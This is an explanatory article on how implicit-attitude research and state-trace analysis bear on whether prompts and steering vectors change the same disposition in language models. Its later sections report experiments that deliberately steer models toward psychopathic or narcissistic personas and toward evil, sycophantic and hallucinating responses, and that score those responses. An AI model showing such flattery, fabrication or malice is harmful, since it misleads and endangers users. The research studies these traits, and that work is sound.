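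This formula gives everyone the same margin of error. Cummins and Hussey instead estimated a separate margin for each person, using data from Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take these tests. They drew trials at random from a person's own results, recalculated the score, and repeated this 2,000 times to see how much it varied. For a race IAT score of 0, which the website had long described as no bias, the interval ran from −0.38 to 0.38, or from a moderate preference for Black people to a moderate preference for White people. At 0.35, the website's threshold for moderate bias, the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.68, barely excluding zero. All of a person's trials came from one sitting, so the method does not capture day-to-day changes, and the uncertainty about someone's usual score is probably greater.

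Cummins and Hussey compared six indirect measures and found that the IAT was the best at detecting whether a person had any preference. The share of participants in whom it detected one was 49 percentage points higher than with the Affect Misattribution Procedure and 58 points higher than with evaluative priming.

Defenders of implicit measures reply that a test can rank individuals poorly and still work well in experiments. De Schryver, Hughes and colleagues (2016), in *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable*, argue that low reliability has no fixed relation to whether a finding will replicate. Suppose everyone in a study responds between 150 and 170 milliseconds faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words. Other laboratories should easily find such a large average effect. But people differ so little that small random variations would reshuffle their ranking each time, and the retest correlation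 would be low. The race IAT shows a similar pattern. Participants who took it twice, two months apart, averaged 0.42 the first time and 0.46 the second.

Noise also limits how closely an indirect measure can agree with self-report. If an IAT and a questionnaire measured the same attitude, with reliabilities of 0.44 and 0.88, the expected correlation between them would be √(0.44 × 0.88), or about 0.62. The correlation between the race IAT and the questionnaires in 1998 was only 0.14, which is too low for noise of this size to explain fully. There must be another cause, such as people correcting their answers or a real difference in what the tests measure.

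Implicit and explicit measures agree more closely on some topics than on others. Forscher and colleagues cite correlations between them that range from 0.07, for attitudes towards approaching or avoiding things, to 0.70, for attitudes towards Democrats and Republicans. Four features of a topic account for about half of this variation: how socially sensitive it is, how much people have thought about it, how directly the two categories oppose each other, and how different people think their own opinion is from other people's. Greenwald and Banaji originally defined implicit attitudes as traces that people cannot accurately identify, which suggests another explanation for the gap between the measures, that people report something different because they don't know their implicit attitudes.

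Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) tested that explanation in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* by asking people to predict their IAT results for five social groups before taking the tests. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though participants' reported attitudes matched their IAT results poorly. One of the studies indicated that participants drew on knowledge of their own reactions, not only on a general idea of how most people would respond. People may therefore notice a gut reaction but choose not to report it as their attitude. This fits both the MODE model and the associative-propositional theory, in which people can reject a feeling that conflicts with their beliefs.

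### Do implicit attitudes predict behaviour?

Three large meta-analyses have measured how well IAT scores predict behaviour. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009) combined 122 research reports on many topics. The average correlation with behaviour, judgments and physiological responses was 0.27 for IAT scores and 0.36 for self-reports. But for behaviour between Black and White people, the correlation was higher for the IAT (0.24) than for self-reports (0.12), as one would expect if people hide or correct their racial attitudes.

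Frederick Oswald and colleagues (2013) reached a less favourable conclusion after looking only at racial and ethnic discrimination and including more of the available results. The IAT correlated with outcomes at about 0.15 for race and 0.12 for ethnicity, and it predicted them no better than simple questionnaires did. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a measure accounts for, so the estimate for race fell from about 6% to about 2%. Greenwald and other defenders objected that Oswald and colleagues had counted many outcomes that nobody had reason to expect the IAT to predict.

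The third and largest, by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues (2019), covered 217 reports and 36,071 people. In a statistical model that included both kinds of measure, each made a small contribution of its own to predicting behaviour, with a coefficient of 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for explicit ones. The results varied widely between studies and depended heavily on the method. For example, correlations were higher when the IAT and the behaviour both involved comparing the same two groups.

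Kurdi and colleagues also tested a central idea of dual-process theories, that implicit attitudes mainly guide behaviour people don't control. Implicit measures predicted controlled and uncontrolled behaviour about equally well, which counts against this idea. But researchers classified the behaviours from published descriptions and may have misjudged how much control people had.

Psychologists still disagree about how to sum up these numbers. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* (Jin, Shiomura and colleagues, 2022) concludes that implicit measures predict behaviour weakly and add a negligible amount to what self-report predicts. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* (Passarelli, Mizael and de Rose, 2026) calls the link to discrimination modest, but notes the argument that small effects can have serious consequences for society. For example,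 if bias lowers an applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%, nobody will notice it in a single application, but 100,000 applications will lead to about 1,000 fewer interviews.

That argument supports studying discrimination across many decisions, but it doesn't make the IAT useful for judging one manager. It also assumes that the bias causes the lost interviews, which a correlation cannot establish.

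### The bias of crowds

Averages over large areas are much more stable over time than individual scores. In work that Roy and colleagues cite, the retest correlation for race IAT averages was 0.03 for US counties, 0.28 for metropolitan and similar areas, and 0.69 for states. Regional averages also correlate with social outcomes. Counties with more anti-Black bias had larger racial gaps in school suspensions and police traffic stops.

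In 2017 Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed the "bias of crowds" explanation, in which the IAT measures which associations come to mind in a particular situation, and so describes a place more than a person. On this view, an individual's score fluctuates because the person's immediate surroundings change, while a state's average remains stable because its residents continue to share the same laws, neighbourhoods and news.

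A later analysis of the data from Lai and colleagues supports this idea. In the days after the interventions, individual scores fluctuated mostly at random, but the average for each university campus returned to its earlier level. The effect of a brief exercise should fade this way if campuses differ in ways that keep bringing certain associations to mind.

The stability of large averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging cancels random error whatever causes the underlying differences. Suppose the true averages of US states have a standard deviation of 0.05, and individual scores within each state have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 50 people per state, state averages from two rounds of testing would correlate at about 0.44. With 2,765 people, the median number per state in the data from Roy and colleagues, the correlation would be about 0.98. These correlations would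 be the same whether the states differed in their situations or in their residents' lasting attitudes. Paul Connor and Ellen Evers (2020) made this objection in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* and argued that implicit bias is probably a personal characteristic that the tests measure badly.

Implicit and explicit measures also correlate more strongly when they are averaged across many people. Roy and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which implicit and explicit averages for states correlated at 0.66, and at up to 0.94 for some kinds of bias. Their own study of 211,133 people found that residents of states with more discriminatory laws on transgender people had more negative attitudes on both measures. Earlier research they cite found a similar pattern for attitudes towards gay people, which improved faster on both measures after US states legalised same-sex marriage. These results suggest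 that the same social conditions influence what people report and how they perform on the IAT, but they don't show how an individual's mind stores either attitude.

### Which dual-process claims survive?

In the table, "failed" means that larger or more careful tests contradicted a claim or found no sign of the effect.

| Claim | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect measures of an attitude can disagree | Supported | Correlations range from 0.07 to 0.70 depending on the topic, and noise alone does not explain the lowest ones |
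| Flashed words can create an implicit attitude that opposes the reported one | Failed | Neither Heycke and colleagues nor the later replication with 593 people found the effect |
| People acquire attitudes from pairings they have not noticed | Disputed | Moran and colleagues found a small effect under one criterion of awareness and none under three others |
| Implicit attitudes change only slowly | Failed | Mann and Ferguson reversed new ones with a single fact, although brief interventions on racial attitudes wore off within days |
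| People do not know their implicit attitudes | Disputed | Hahn and colleagues found that people predicted their IAT results accurately |
| The IAT measures a lasting characteristic of a person | Disputed | Retest correlations are low, but the reliable part of the scores appears stable over years |
| Implicit measures predict behaviour beyond self-report | Disputed | Kurdi and colleagues found a small extra contribution, which Jin and colleagues consider negligible |
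| Implicit attitudes mainly guide behaviour that people do not control | Disputed | Kurdi and colleagues found that implicit measures predicted controlled behaviour about as well |
| Changing implicit scores changes behaviour | Failed | Forscher and colleagues found no such link across 492 studies, most of them of brief interventions |

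## What evidence would show two dispositions instead of one?

Suppose an instruction makes a language model describe itself as a risk-taker but barely changes the bets it chooses, while a steering vector changes both. A single disposition could produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that separate dispositions lie behind the model's words and its choices, or that the instruction reaches only the one behind its words. Psychologists have often inferred separate processes from dissociations, results in which an intervention changes one measure and leaves another unchanged or moves it the other way. As Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, this inference is flawed because a single process can produce the same patterns.

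### How one disposition can look like two

Suppose a model's willingness to take risks is a single hidden quantity x, which starts at −1. When asked whether it takes risks, the model says yes with probability σ(x). When offered a bet, it picks the risky option with probability σ(x − 3). The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. Subtracting 3 means x must be 3 higher for the model to pick the risky option as often as it says yes. An instruction adds 2 to x, and a steering vector adds 5.

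| Condition | Hidden quantity x | Self-report, σ(x) | Risky action, σ(x − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −1 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Instruction | 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Steering vector | 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The instruction and the vector act on the same disposition, and the vector pushes it further. But an experimenter sees only the last two columns, where the instruction raises self-report by 46 percentage points and risky action by 10, while the vector raises each by 71. From those figures, the instruction seems to change only what the model says, while the vector seems to change what it does as well. With 50 bets per condition, the experimenter would expect about one risky choice without the instruction and six with it. A standard significance test would not find a significant difference between those counts, so the experimenter might even report that the instruction had no effect on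 choices.

The apparent dissociation arises because σ is steep in the middle and nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Converting each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), undoes σ. On that scale, the instruction raises both measures by 2 and the vector raises both by 5, so the dissociation disappears. But this works only because the example uses σ for both measures. In a real experiment, nobody knows the curve that links a disposition to each measure.

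Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, found the same weakness in research on human reasoning. In one experiment they re-examined, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. Under time pressure, their answers depended more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed. The original researchers attributed this to two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and reflective. Stephens and colleagues showed that a single quantity, such as how strong an argument seems, could also explain the results if its relationship to people's answers can be nonlinear.

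To conclude from a single dissociation that an instruction left a disposition untouched, the experimenter also has to assume that the measure would have registered any change, however small. No psychological test is that sensitive. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, compare this to reading a barometer that sometimes sticks until someone knocks on the glass, so the air pressure may have changed even when the needle stays still.

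### Why a double dissociation is stronger

If the first two rows of the table stayed the same but the vector gave a self-report of 0.60 and risky action of 0.73, the results would show a double dissociation, in which one condition scores higher than the other on one measure and lower on the second. The instruction would produce more risky self-descriptions than the vector (0.73 against 0.60) but fewer risky choices (0.12 against 0.73).

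A single quantity x could not produce these numbers if raising it never lowers either measure. It would have to be higher under the instruction to explain the self-reports, but higher under the vector to explain the choices. The argument doesn't depend on σ, because it holds for any two curves that rise or stay level as x increases.

Two quantities can produce the changed results. Suppose s drives self-report and starts at −1, while r drives choices and starts at −4. If the instruction adds 2 to both, and the vector adds 1.4 to s and 5 to r, then applying σ to each quantity gives exactly those results.

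*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) discusses real cases from vision research. In one kind of experiment, a small shape flashes on a screen, followed by a larger shape that makes it harder to see. People respond to the larger shape, and do so faster when the two match. Under some conditions, lengthening the interval between the shapes strengthens this effect while making people worse at identifying the small one. The two measures therefore can't both rise with how clearly people see the small shape. The 2006 experiment by Rydell and colleagues, in which ratings and IAT scores moved in opposite directions, would have been similar evidence about attitudes if it had replicated.

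### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, extends this comparison to any number of conditions. The analysis plots each condition as a point on a graph, with one measure on each axis. If a single quantity drives both measures and both rise with it, all the points lie on one rising curve, whether a prompt or a steering vector produced them.

In the original example, the points (0.27, 0.02), (0.73, 0.12) and (0.98, 0.73) lie on one rising curve. In the changed example, the vector's point (0.60, 0.73) is above and to the left of the instruction's point (0.73, 0.12), so no rising curve passes through both. Ashby and Bamber (2022) proved in *State trace analysis* that one rising curve fits the results if and only if they contain no double dissociation.

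Real data are noisy, so researchers need a statistical test of whether the points depart from the curve by more than chance would produce. Stephens and colleagues ran 16 such tests on data from nine papers that advocates had cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning. Most of the papers did not report how much scores varied between people. Six of the 16 tests gave evidence of more than one quantity when Stephens and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 0.10 for those papers, and none did when they assumed 0.20.

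These results weaken the case for two kinds of reasoning without showing that there is only one. A small experiment may miss a real departure from the curve, and two systems can also produce points that lie on it. Ashby and Bamber make a similar criticism of Stephens and colleagues' reanalysis of 28 papers on how people learn categories. The theory behind those studies predicted only single dissociations, which are compatible with one rising curve, so finding such a curve is not evidence against the theory.

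### How a double dissociation can mislead

Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, define a double dissociation more loosely, as two complementary single ones, where one intervention changes only the first measure and another changes only the second. A single hidden quantity, x, can produce nearly the same pattern. Suppose self-report is σ(x − 3), risky action is σ(x + 3), and x starts at 0, which gives 0.05 and 0.95. An instruction that adds 3 to x raises self-report to 0.50 but barely changes risky action, which is already near its maximum. A vector that subtracts 3 from x lowers risky action to 0.50 but barely changes self-report, which is already near its minimum. The instruction appears to affect only self-report and the vector only risky action, but both change x, and the baseline and the two results lie on one rising curve when the measures are plotted against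 each other.

A true crossing can also mislead if researchers are wrong about whether a measure rises or falls as x increases. If x raises one score and lowers the other, a change in x alone will move them in opposite directions. Dunn and Kirsner therefore proposed looking for a "reversed association", in which the measures rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. The changed example shows this pattern, because both measures rise from no intervention to the instruction, and then self-report falls while risky action rises from the instruction to the vector. Schmidt and colleagues reply that this pattern is needed only when the direction of a measure is unknown. They argue that an ordinary double dissociation is enough to reject a single process when researchers know the direction.

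The direction seems clear for questions about risk and choices between bets, but strong steering could disrupt it. Bigelow and colleagues found that behaviour stops tracking m at high strengths. If a very strong vector makes a model's answers partly incoherent, the model may say yes less often even though its appetite for risk is still rising. The incoherent self-report would then look like evidence of a second disposition.

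Even a sound double dissociation shows only that at least two quantities vary, which can happen within a single system. Yeates and colleagues trained copies of a small neural network with 20 hidden units on sequences that followed one of two rules. They used two learning rates, which control how much each example changes the network's weights, and plotted how well the network learned one rule against how well it learned the other as training went on. The two rates gave two separate curves, although most psychologists would call the network a single system.

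Ashby and Bamber illustrate the problem with a cannonball, whose flight depends on its initial speed and angle. One observer could say that a single process governs the flight, because Newton's laws explain all of it. Another could count two processes, one that sets the speed and one that sets the angle. A third could also count two, but choose horizontal and vertical motion. All three would predict the same graph. Using a formal definition of a system, Ashby and Bamber proved that single-system and multiple-system models can produce the same state-trace plots, except for those with perfectly horizontal or vertical stretches.

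In a language model, the extra quantity might be the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured, which an instruction could increase without affecting the model's bets. An instruction to say "I take risks" could change the model's self-reports even more directly. The extra quantity would count as a second disposition only if it shaped the model's responses stably across many situations.

### When the tasks differ in form

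Two measures can also disagree because their tasks differ. *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?* (Payne, Burkley and Stokes, 2008) calls the similarity between tests "structural fit". For example, a questionnaire on race might ask for an opinion about school integration on a nine-point scale, while an indirect test records how people react to faces. The scores could disagree because people are responding to different things, or because their responses are measured differently, and neither reason depends on whether an attitude is implicit.

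To remove such differences, Payne and colleagues gave 75 students two versions of the Affect Misattribution Procedure, using pictures of faces. In the usual, indirect version, students rated the Chinese character that followed each face and tried to ignore the face. In the direct version, they rated the face and tried to ignore the character. Both versions used the same faces and four-point scale, so the main difference was whether the students intended to express what they felt about the faces.

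The direct and indirect ratings correlated at 0.64, but each correlated with two standard questionnaires at only about 0.25. The low correlation is more surprising for the direct ratings, because participants openly state their attitudes both in those ratings and in the questionnaires. In a second study, the correlations between indirect and direct tests ranged from 0.21 to 0.65 and tended to be higher when the tests were more similar.

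A shared format could create false agreement, for example if some people's ratings follow the same pattern whatever they are judging. Payne and colleagues checked this by having students use the same format to rate faces and pictures of beer and water. Attitudes towards race and drinks did not correlate significantly, so the format alone did not produce the agreement.

Some differences between direct and indirect ratings remained even when the tasks matched. In a fourth study, the two ratings correlated at 0.71 among students told to answer honestly even if their views were not "politically correct", but at only 0.31 among students told to watch for bias in themselves. Because the tasks matched, this gap is good evidence that students corrected their direct ratings. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test* also found that, among 287 people tested on up to seven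 topics, a model with separate implicit and explicit attitudes fitted better than one with a single attitude per topic, even after accounting for the effects of method.

The same problem arises when an experimenter compares a model's rating of "I enjoy taking risks" with its choice between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $120. A closer match would use the same two options in both tasks, asking the model to say which it prefers in one and to place the bet in the other, so that both tasks also concern the same thing. Schmidt and Biafora insist on this in vision research, where asking people about a shape's colour cannot show whether they saw its outline.

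### A checklist for comparing prompts and vectors

1. Match the strength. Adjust m until the vector and the prompt give the same self-report, well away from 0 and 1, and then compare the choices. In the original example, a vector weakened to add only 2 to x would give 0.73 and 0.12, exactly like the instruction.
2. Use several doses. Try several values of m, and vary the prompt from mild to forceful wording or from a few worked examples to many. The results of the two methods should overlap on at least one measure, since otherwise, as Yeates and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether they follow the same curve.
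3. Keep the task format the same. Use the same options, labels and answer scale for self-report and choices, and change only what the model has to do with them.
4. Add random vectors of the same length at the same layer. If they change the model's choices as much as the steering vector does, the cause may be the disturbance itself and not anything to do with risk.
5. Try several prompts. A single instruction may fail because of its wording, so include other wordings, persona descriptions and worked examples. For the same reason, build the steering vector from more than one set of texts.
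6. Test new situations. Choose the prompt and the steering strength using bets about money, for example, then test both on medical or career decisions, with some questions reversed and the option labels swapped. If an effect appears only in the original bets, the intervention has changed a narrow set of responses, and there is little reason to call that a disposition.

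## Do instructions and steering vectors change the same thing inside a model?

Prompts and steering vectors first change different things inside a model, but their effects seem to become more alike in its later layers. The best evidence that they change the same thing comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who varied the number of worked examples in a prompt and the strength of steering together. One short equation predicted how often the model gave a persona's answers across most of the range they tested. They conclude that examples and steering both change the model's belief in a concept, such as a narcissistic persona. But their prompts contained examples, not instructions, and models process the two partly through different components.

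### One equation for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should change a belief. Suppose the model could answer questions as a narcissist would (c) or as anyone else would (c′). Before it sees any examples, it favours c′, and the prior odds p(c)/p(c′) express by how much. A set of examples x in which someone answers like a narcissist is more probable under c than under c′. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

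log-odds of c = log(p(c)/p(c′)) + log(p(x|c)/p(x|c′))

The first term does not depend on the examples, so it is a constant, b. Earlier work on long prompts found that each further example improves a model's predictions by less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example contribute A/n^α to the second term, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions of N examples gives approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α), whereas equal contributions would give a total proportional to N.

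For steering, they assume that the model represents the persona as a direction d. They also assume that the log-odds of c rise in proportion to v·d, which measures how much of that direction the activation v contains. Steering replaces v with v + m·d, and

(v + m·d)·d = v·d + m(d·d)

The log-odds therefore rise by the same amount for each unit of m, whatever the prompt contains. Calling that amount a gives the full equation:

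log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The steering term a·m does not depend on the prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as changing the model's prior belief and examples in the prompt as giving it evidence.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the log-odds are a·m − 4 + √N. Without steering, the persona's answer reaches a probability of 50% when √N = 4, which takes 16 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, √N needs to reach only 2, which takes 4 examples, and if steering subtracts 2, it takes 36. The table shows the probability of the persona's answer in each case.

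| Examples | Steering subtracts 2 | No steering | Steering adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples and by 38 with four, so the effects add up only on the log-odds scale.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point N*, the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes as likely as not:

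N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

### How well the equation predicts a model's answers

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas: a psychopathic one, a Machiavellian one, a narcissistic one, one that subscribed to moral nihilism, and one that believed life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model 1,000 questions about whether a statement was something it would say. The persona would answer yes to half of them and no to the other half, so a general tendency to agree, like the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured, could not be mistaken for adopting the persona.

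They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 12, where steering worked best, and tested 29 steering strengths with 25 different example counts, from 0 to 128. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted a, b, γ and α for each persona, leaving out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting their results from the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities, averaged across the five personas, and 0.97 for crossover points.

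The equation also worked for other models. The correlation for probabilities was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science. The correlation was 0.96 in a task without a persona, where the model had to learn switched labels for the sentiment of financial news.

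These correlations are a more lenient test than they look. The models adopted the personas after fairly few examples, so many of the averages are close to 1, where a large error in log-odds makes little difference to the probability. For instance, log-odds of 4 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998. The equation also describes averages over many prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits those better than the raw data.

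Steering stops having a steady effect when it is too strong. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the log-odds steadily only up to a strength of about 3 in either direction for the first three personas, and about 1.5 for the other two. At very high strengths, the answers fell to chance, even when the prompt contained many examples. Phi-4-mini-instruct did not respond to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that it may represent beliefs non-linearly, that their method may have built poor vectors for it, or that it may not represent the concepts.

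### Could two separate quantities add up in the same way?

Examples and steering could change different quantities inside a model and still fit the same data. Suppose examples raise one quantity, s, steering raises another, r, and the log-odds of the persona's answer are −4 + s + r. If s = √N and r = a·m, this is the equation from the worked example, with the same crossover points. The model would combine the two quantities only when producing its answer. More data of the same kind could not distinguish this account from one in which both methods change a single belief.

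The structure of a language model makes it plausible that examples and steering change different numbers in the activation but have effects on the log-odds that add up. Each layer adds its results to the activation, and the model computes the log-odds between two possible next tokens from a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. In a simple case, the final activation has two numbers, each with a weight of 1. If examples add (2, 0) to it and steering adds (0, 2), each raises the log-odds by 2, and together they raise them by 4.

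A second measure could distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the model also makes choices, and the log-odds of the choice that fits the persona are −4 + s/2 + r. Sixteen examples give s = 4, which raises the self-report to 0.50 but the choices only to 0.12. Steering with r = 4 raises both to 0.50. On a state-trace plot, these two points could lie on one rising curve only if it had a vertical stretch, and slightly stronger examples would rule out even that. But for each persona, Bigelow and colleagues recorded only self-reports, the model's answers about what it would say. The experiment therefore leaves open whether examples and steering would have the same effect on what the model does.

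Another result from Bigelow and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a single fixed direction. They built some steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples, and the similarity to the usual vectors dropped sharply as soon as the prompt contained an example. If the persona always corresponded to one direction, both kinds of vector should point roughly the same way. The vectors built with examples also had weaker effects when all the vectors were scaled to the same length. Bigelow and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and say it needs further work.

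A more direct check is to measure how far a prompt moves the model's activations along the steering vector. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses this measurement to forecast how a chatbot will behave. It takes the activation at the last token of the system prompt, which contains the chatbot's standing instructions, and projects it onto the steering vector for a trait. To calibrate the forecast, the researchers generated prompts for five levels of each trait and compared the projections with those levels. If instructions and steering change the same thing inside the model, the projection should rise with the trait level.

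### What an instruction does to the activations

An instruction contains no examples to count, so the equation has no term for it. Heyman and Vandeputte instead treat a prompt as a kind of steering. They measured how the activations at each token differ with and without an instruction, and these differences are the vectors that the instruction in effect adds. If all these vectors had the same direction and length at a given layer, the instruction would be equivalent to ordinary steering at that layer.

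But their lengths vary from token to token. In responses that an instruction had made sycophantic, the vectors were longest at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from sycophancy. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for worked examples, where vectors that could transfer a task from one prompt to another tended to form only at key tokens, such as the colon just before the answer.

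An instruction's influence also varies from layer to layer. Heyman and Vandeputte separated its contribution at each layer from its earlier contributions. In eight of nine model-trait combinations, the last large contribution came at the layer that earlier researchers had picked for steering, or at the layer just before. This fits the idea that instructions and steering vectors change the same thing, because a vector at that layer is added where the instruction has made most of its contribution.

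To test whether a single direction is enough, Heyman and Vandeputte built a replacement for the instruction. It adds a vector z at every token but lets the strength depend on the activation already there:

v′ = v + m·λ(v)·z, where λ(v) = max(0, w·v + q)

Here w is a vector and q is a number, both learned in training. Suppose w = (1, 0), q = −2, z = (0, 1) and m = 1. A token with the activation (1, 5) gives w·v + q = −1, so λ is 0 and the activation stays the same. A token with the activation (4, 1) gives 2, so the activation becomes (4, 3). The replacement can therefore act strongly on some tokens and leave others unchanged, as an instruction does.

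They trained it on responses that a model gave under an instruction, keeping only coherent ones that showed the trait. They adjusted w, q and z to bring the activations without the instruction as close as possible to those with it. One version acted at a single layer and another at every layer. For comparison, they trained constant vectors the same way.

The table gives average scores for the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). A language model scored how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the steering methods at strengths where the responses were about as coherent as those produced with an instruction.

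| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the instruction, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Replacement with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the instruction, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement with varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
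| Instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When steering at a single layer, varying the strength across tokens helped in all three models, but much of the improvement over the usual vector came from learning from the instruction. When steering at every layer, constant vectors did about as well as the replacement. A method can therefore match an instruction's effect on behaviour without copying its uneven pattern across tokens.

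Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the activations themselves. They divided the distance between a method's effect and the instruction's effect by the size of the instruction's effect. A result of 0 means perfect imitation, and 1 means the method comes no closer than leaving the model unsteered. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the replacement at every layer imitated the instruction very closely. From layer 10 onwards, it came closer than paraphrases of the instruction did.

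When the researchers added a constant vector at a single layer, the error at that layer rose above 1, meaning the activations were further from the instructed state than they would have been without steering. In later layers the error fell below 1, because those layers had turned the uniform change into something closer to the effect of an instruction. Other models and traits showed similar trends. This is the best evidence here from inside the models that the two methods converge.

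The evidence is biased towards agreement, however. Heyman and Vandeputte learned their vectors from instructed responses, and many other researchers build steering vectors from prompts that request or suppress a trait, so these vectors are likely to resemble the effects of prompts. A stricter test would use vectors built from texts without any instructions. Fitting a vector to a prompt also does not show that every vector has a prompt that could reproduce it.

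Other instructions were harder to reduce to a single direction. Heyman and Vandeputte tested rules about a response's format, such as how many sections it should have. For several kinds of rule, training the replacement to imitate the instructed activations hardly brought the model's activations closer to them. Training it to reproduce only the words of the response worked better. With the single-layer version, Gemma-2-9B followed 66% of the rules after this training and 48% after training on the activations. Steering can therefore make a model obey an instruction without recreating the instruction's internal effects. The method covers only single instructions, not the long system prompts that most chatbots use.

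### Instructions and examples take partly different routes

Comparing "prompting" with steering assumes that prompting is one thing. Researchers have tested this by looking at attention heads. The attention step in each layer consists of many heads that work in parallel, and each brings in different information from earlier tokens. Some heads seem to carry information about which task the prompt calls for. Eric Todd and colleagues showed that adding up the outputs of a few such heads gives a "function vector", which can make a model perform the task when the prompt does not specify it. To find one for naming capital cities, an experimenter does the following:

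1. Give the model prompts with ten examples, such as Japan and Tokyo or France and Paris, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer define the task.
3. In the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes. Repeat this for every head.
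4. Add up the average outputs of the 20 heads that helped most.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with heads that find and copy earlier tokens. In 12 language models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, applied the procedure to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the shuffled examples with text that conveyed nothing about the task, including instructions for other tasks. They tested about 50 simple tasks, mainly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the best models, function vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts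 that contained neither instructions nor examples.

The two kinds of function vector came from mostly different attention heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter models. Even four is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average. In the shared heads, the outputs for instructions and examples were more alike in later layers, which resembles the convergence that Heyman and Vandeputte found.

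Davidson and colleagues also found that adding both function vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, as one would expect if the two carried different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from steering more strongly. They note that their method cannot rule out a common representation of the task, because another method might find one.

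Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested the split by suppressing attention heads. They gave every head in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct an adjustable gate that could turn its output down or off. They then looked for gate settings that stopped the model from learning a task from ten examples but let it follow an instruction accompanied by one example. They chose the settings using five tasks and tested them on a sixth, repeating this until they had tested on each of the six. Accuracy with ten examples fell to zero, while accuracy with an instruction held up well in three of the six tasks. They also looked for settings with the opposite effect, and these disabled instructions while accuracy with examples held up well in four of the six.

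Turning singular nouns into plurals shows both the split and its limits. Before any gating, accuracy was 98% with either kind of prompt.

| Gates set to disable | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0% | 21% |
| Instructions | 92% | 0% |

A single quantity that raises both scores, such as how clearly the model has identified the task, could not produce this double dissociation. But disabling the heads used for examples also lowered accuracy with an instruction from 98% to 21%, so the two kinds of prompt probably share some of the heads they need.

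In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more overlap by looking for a different kind of head. They translated each head's output into the words it most promoted. For some heads, the top words included descriptions of the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads on average across 17 tasks. Copying the heads' average outputs from either kind of prompt into one that did not specify the task improved accuracy by a similar amount.

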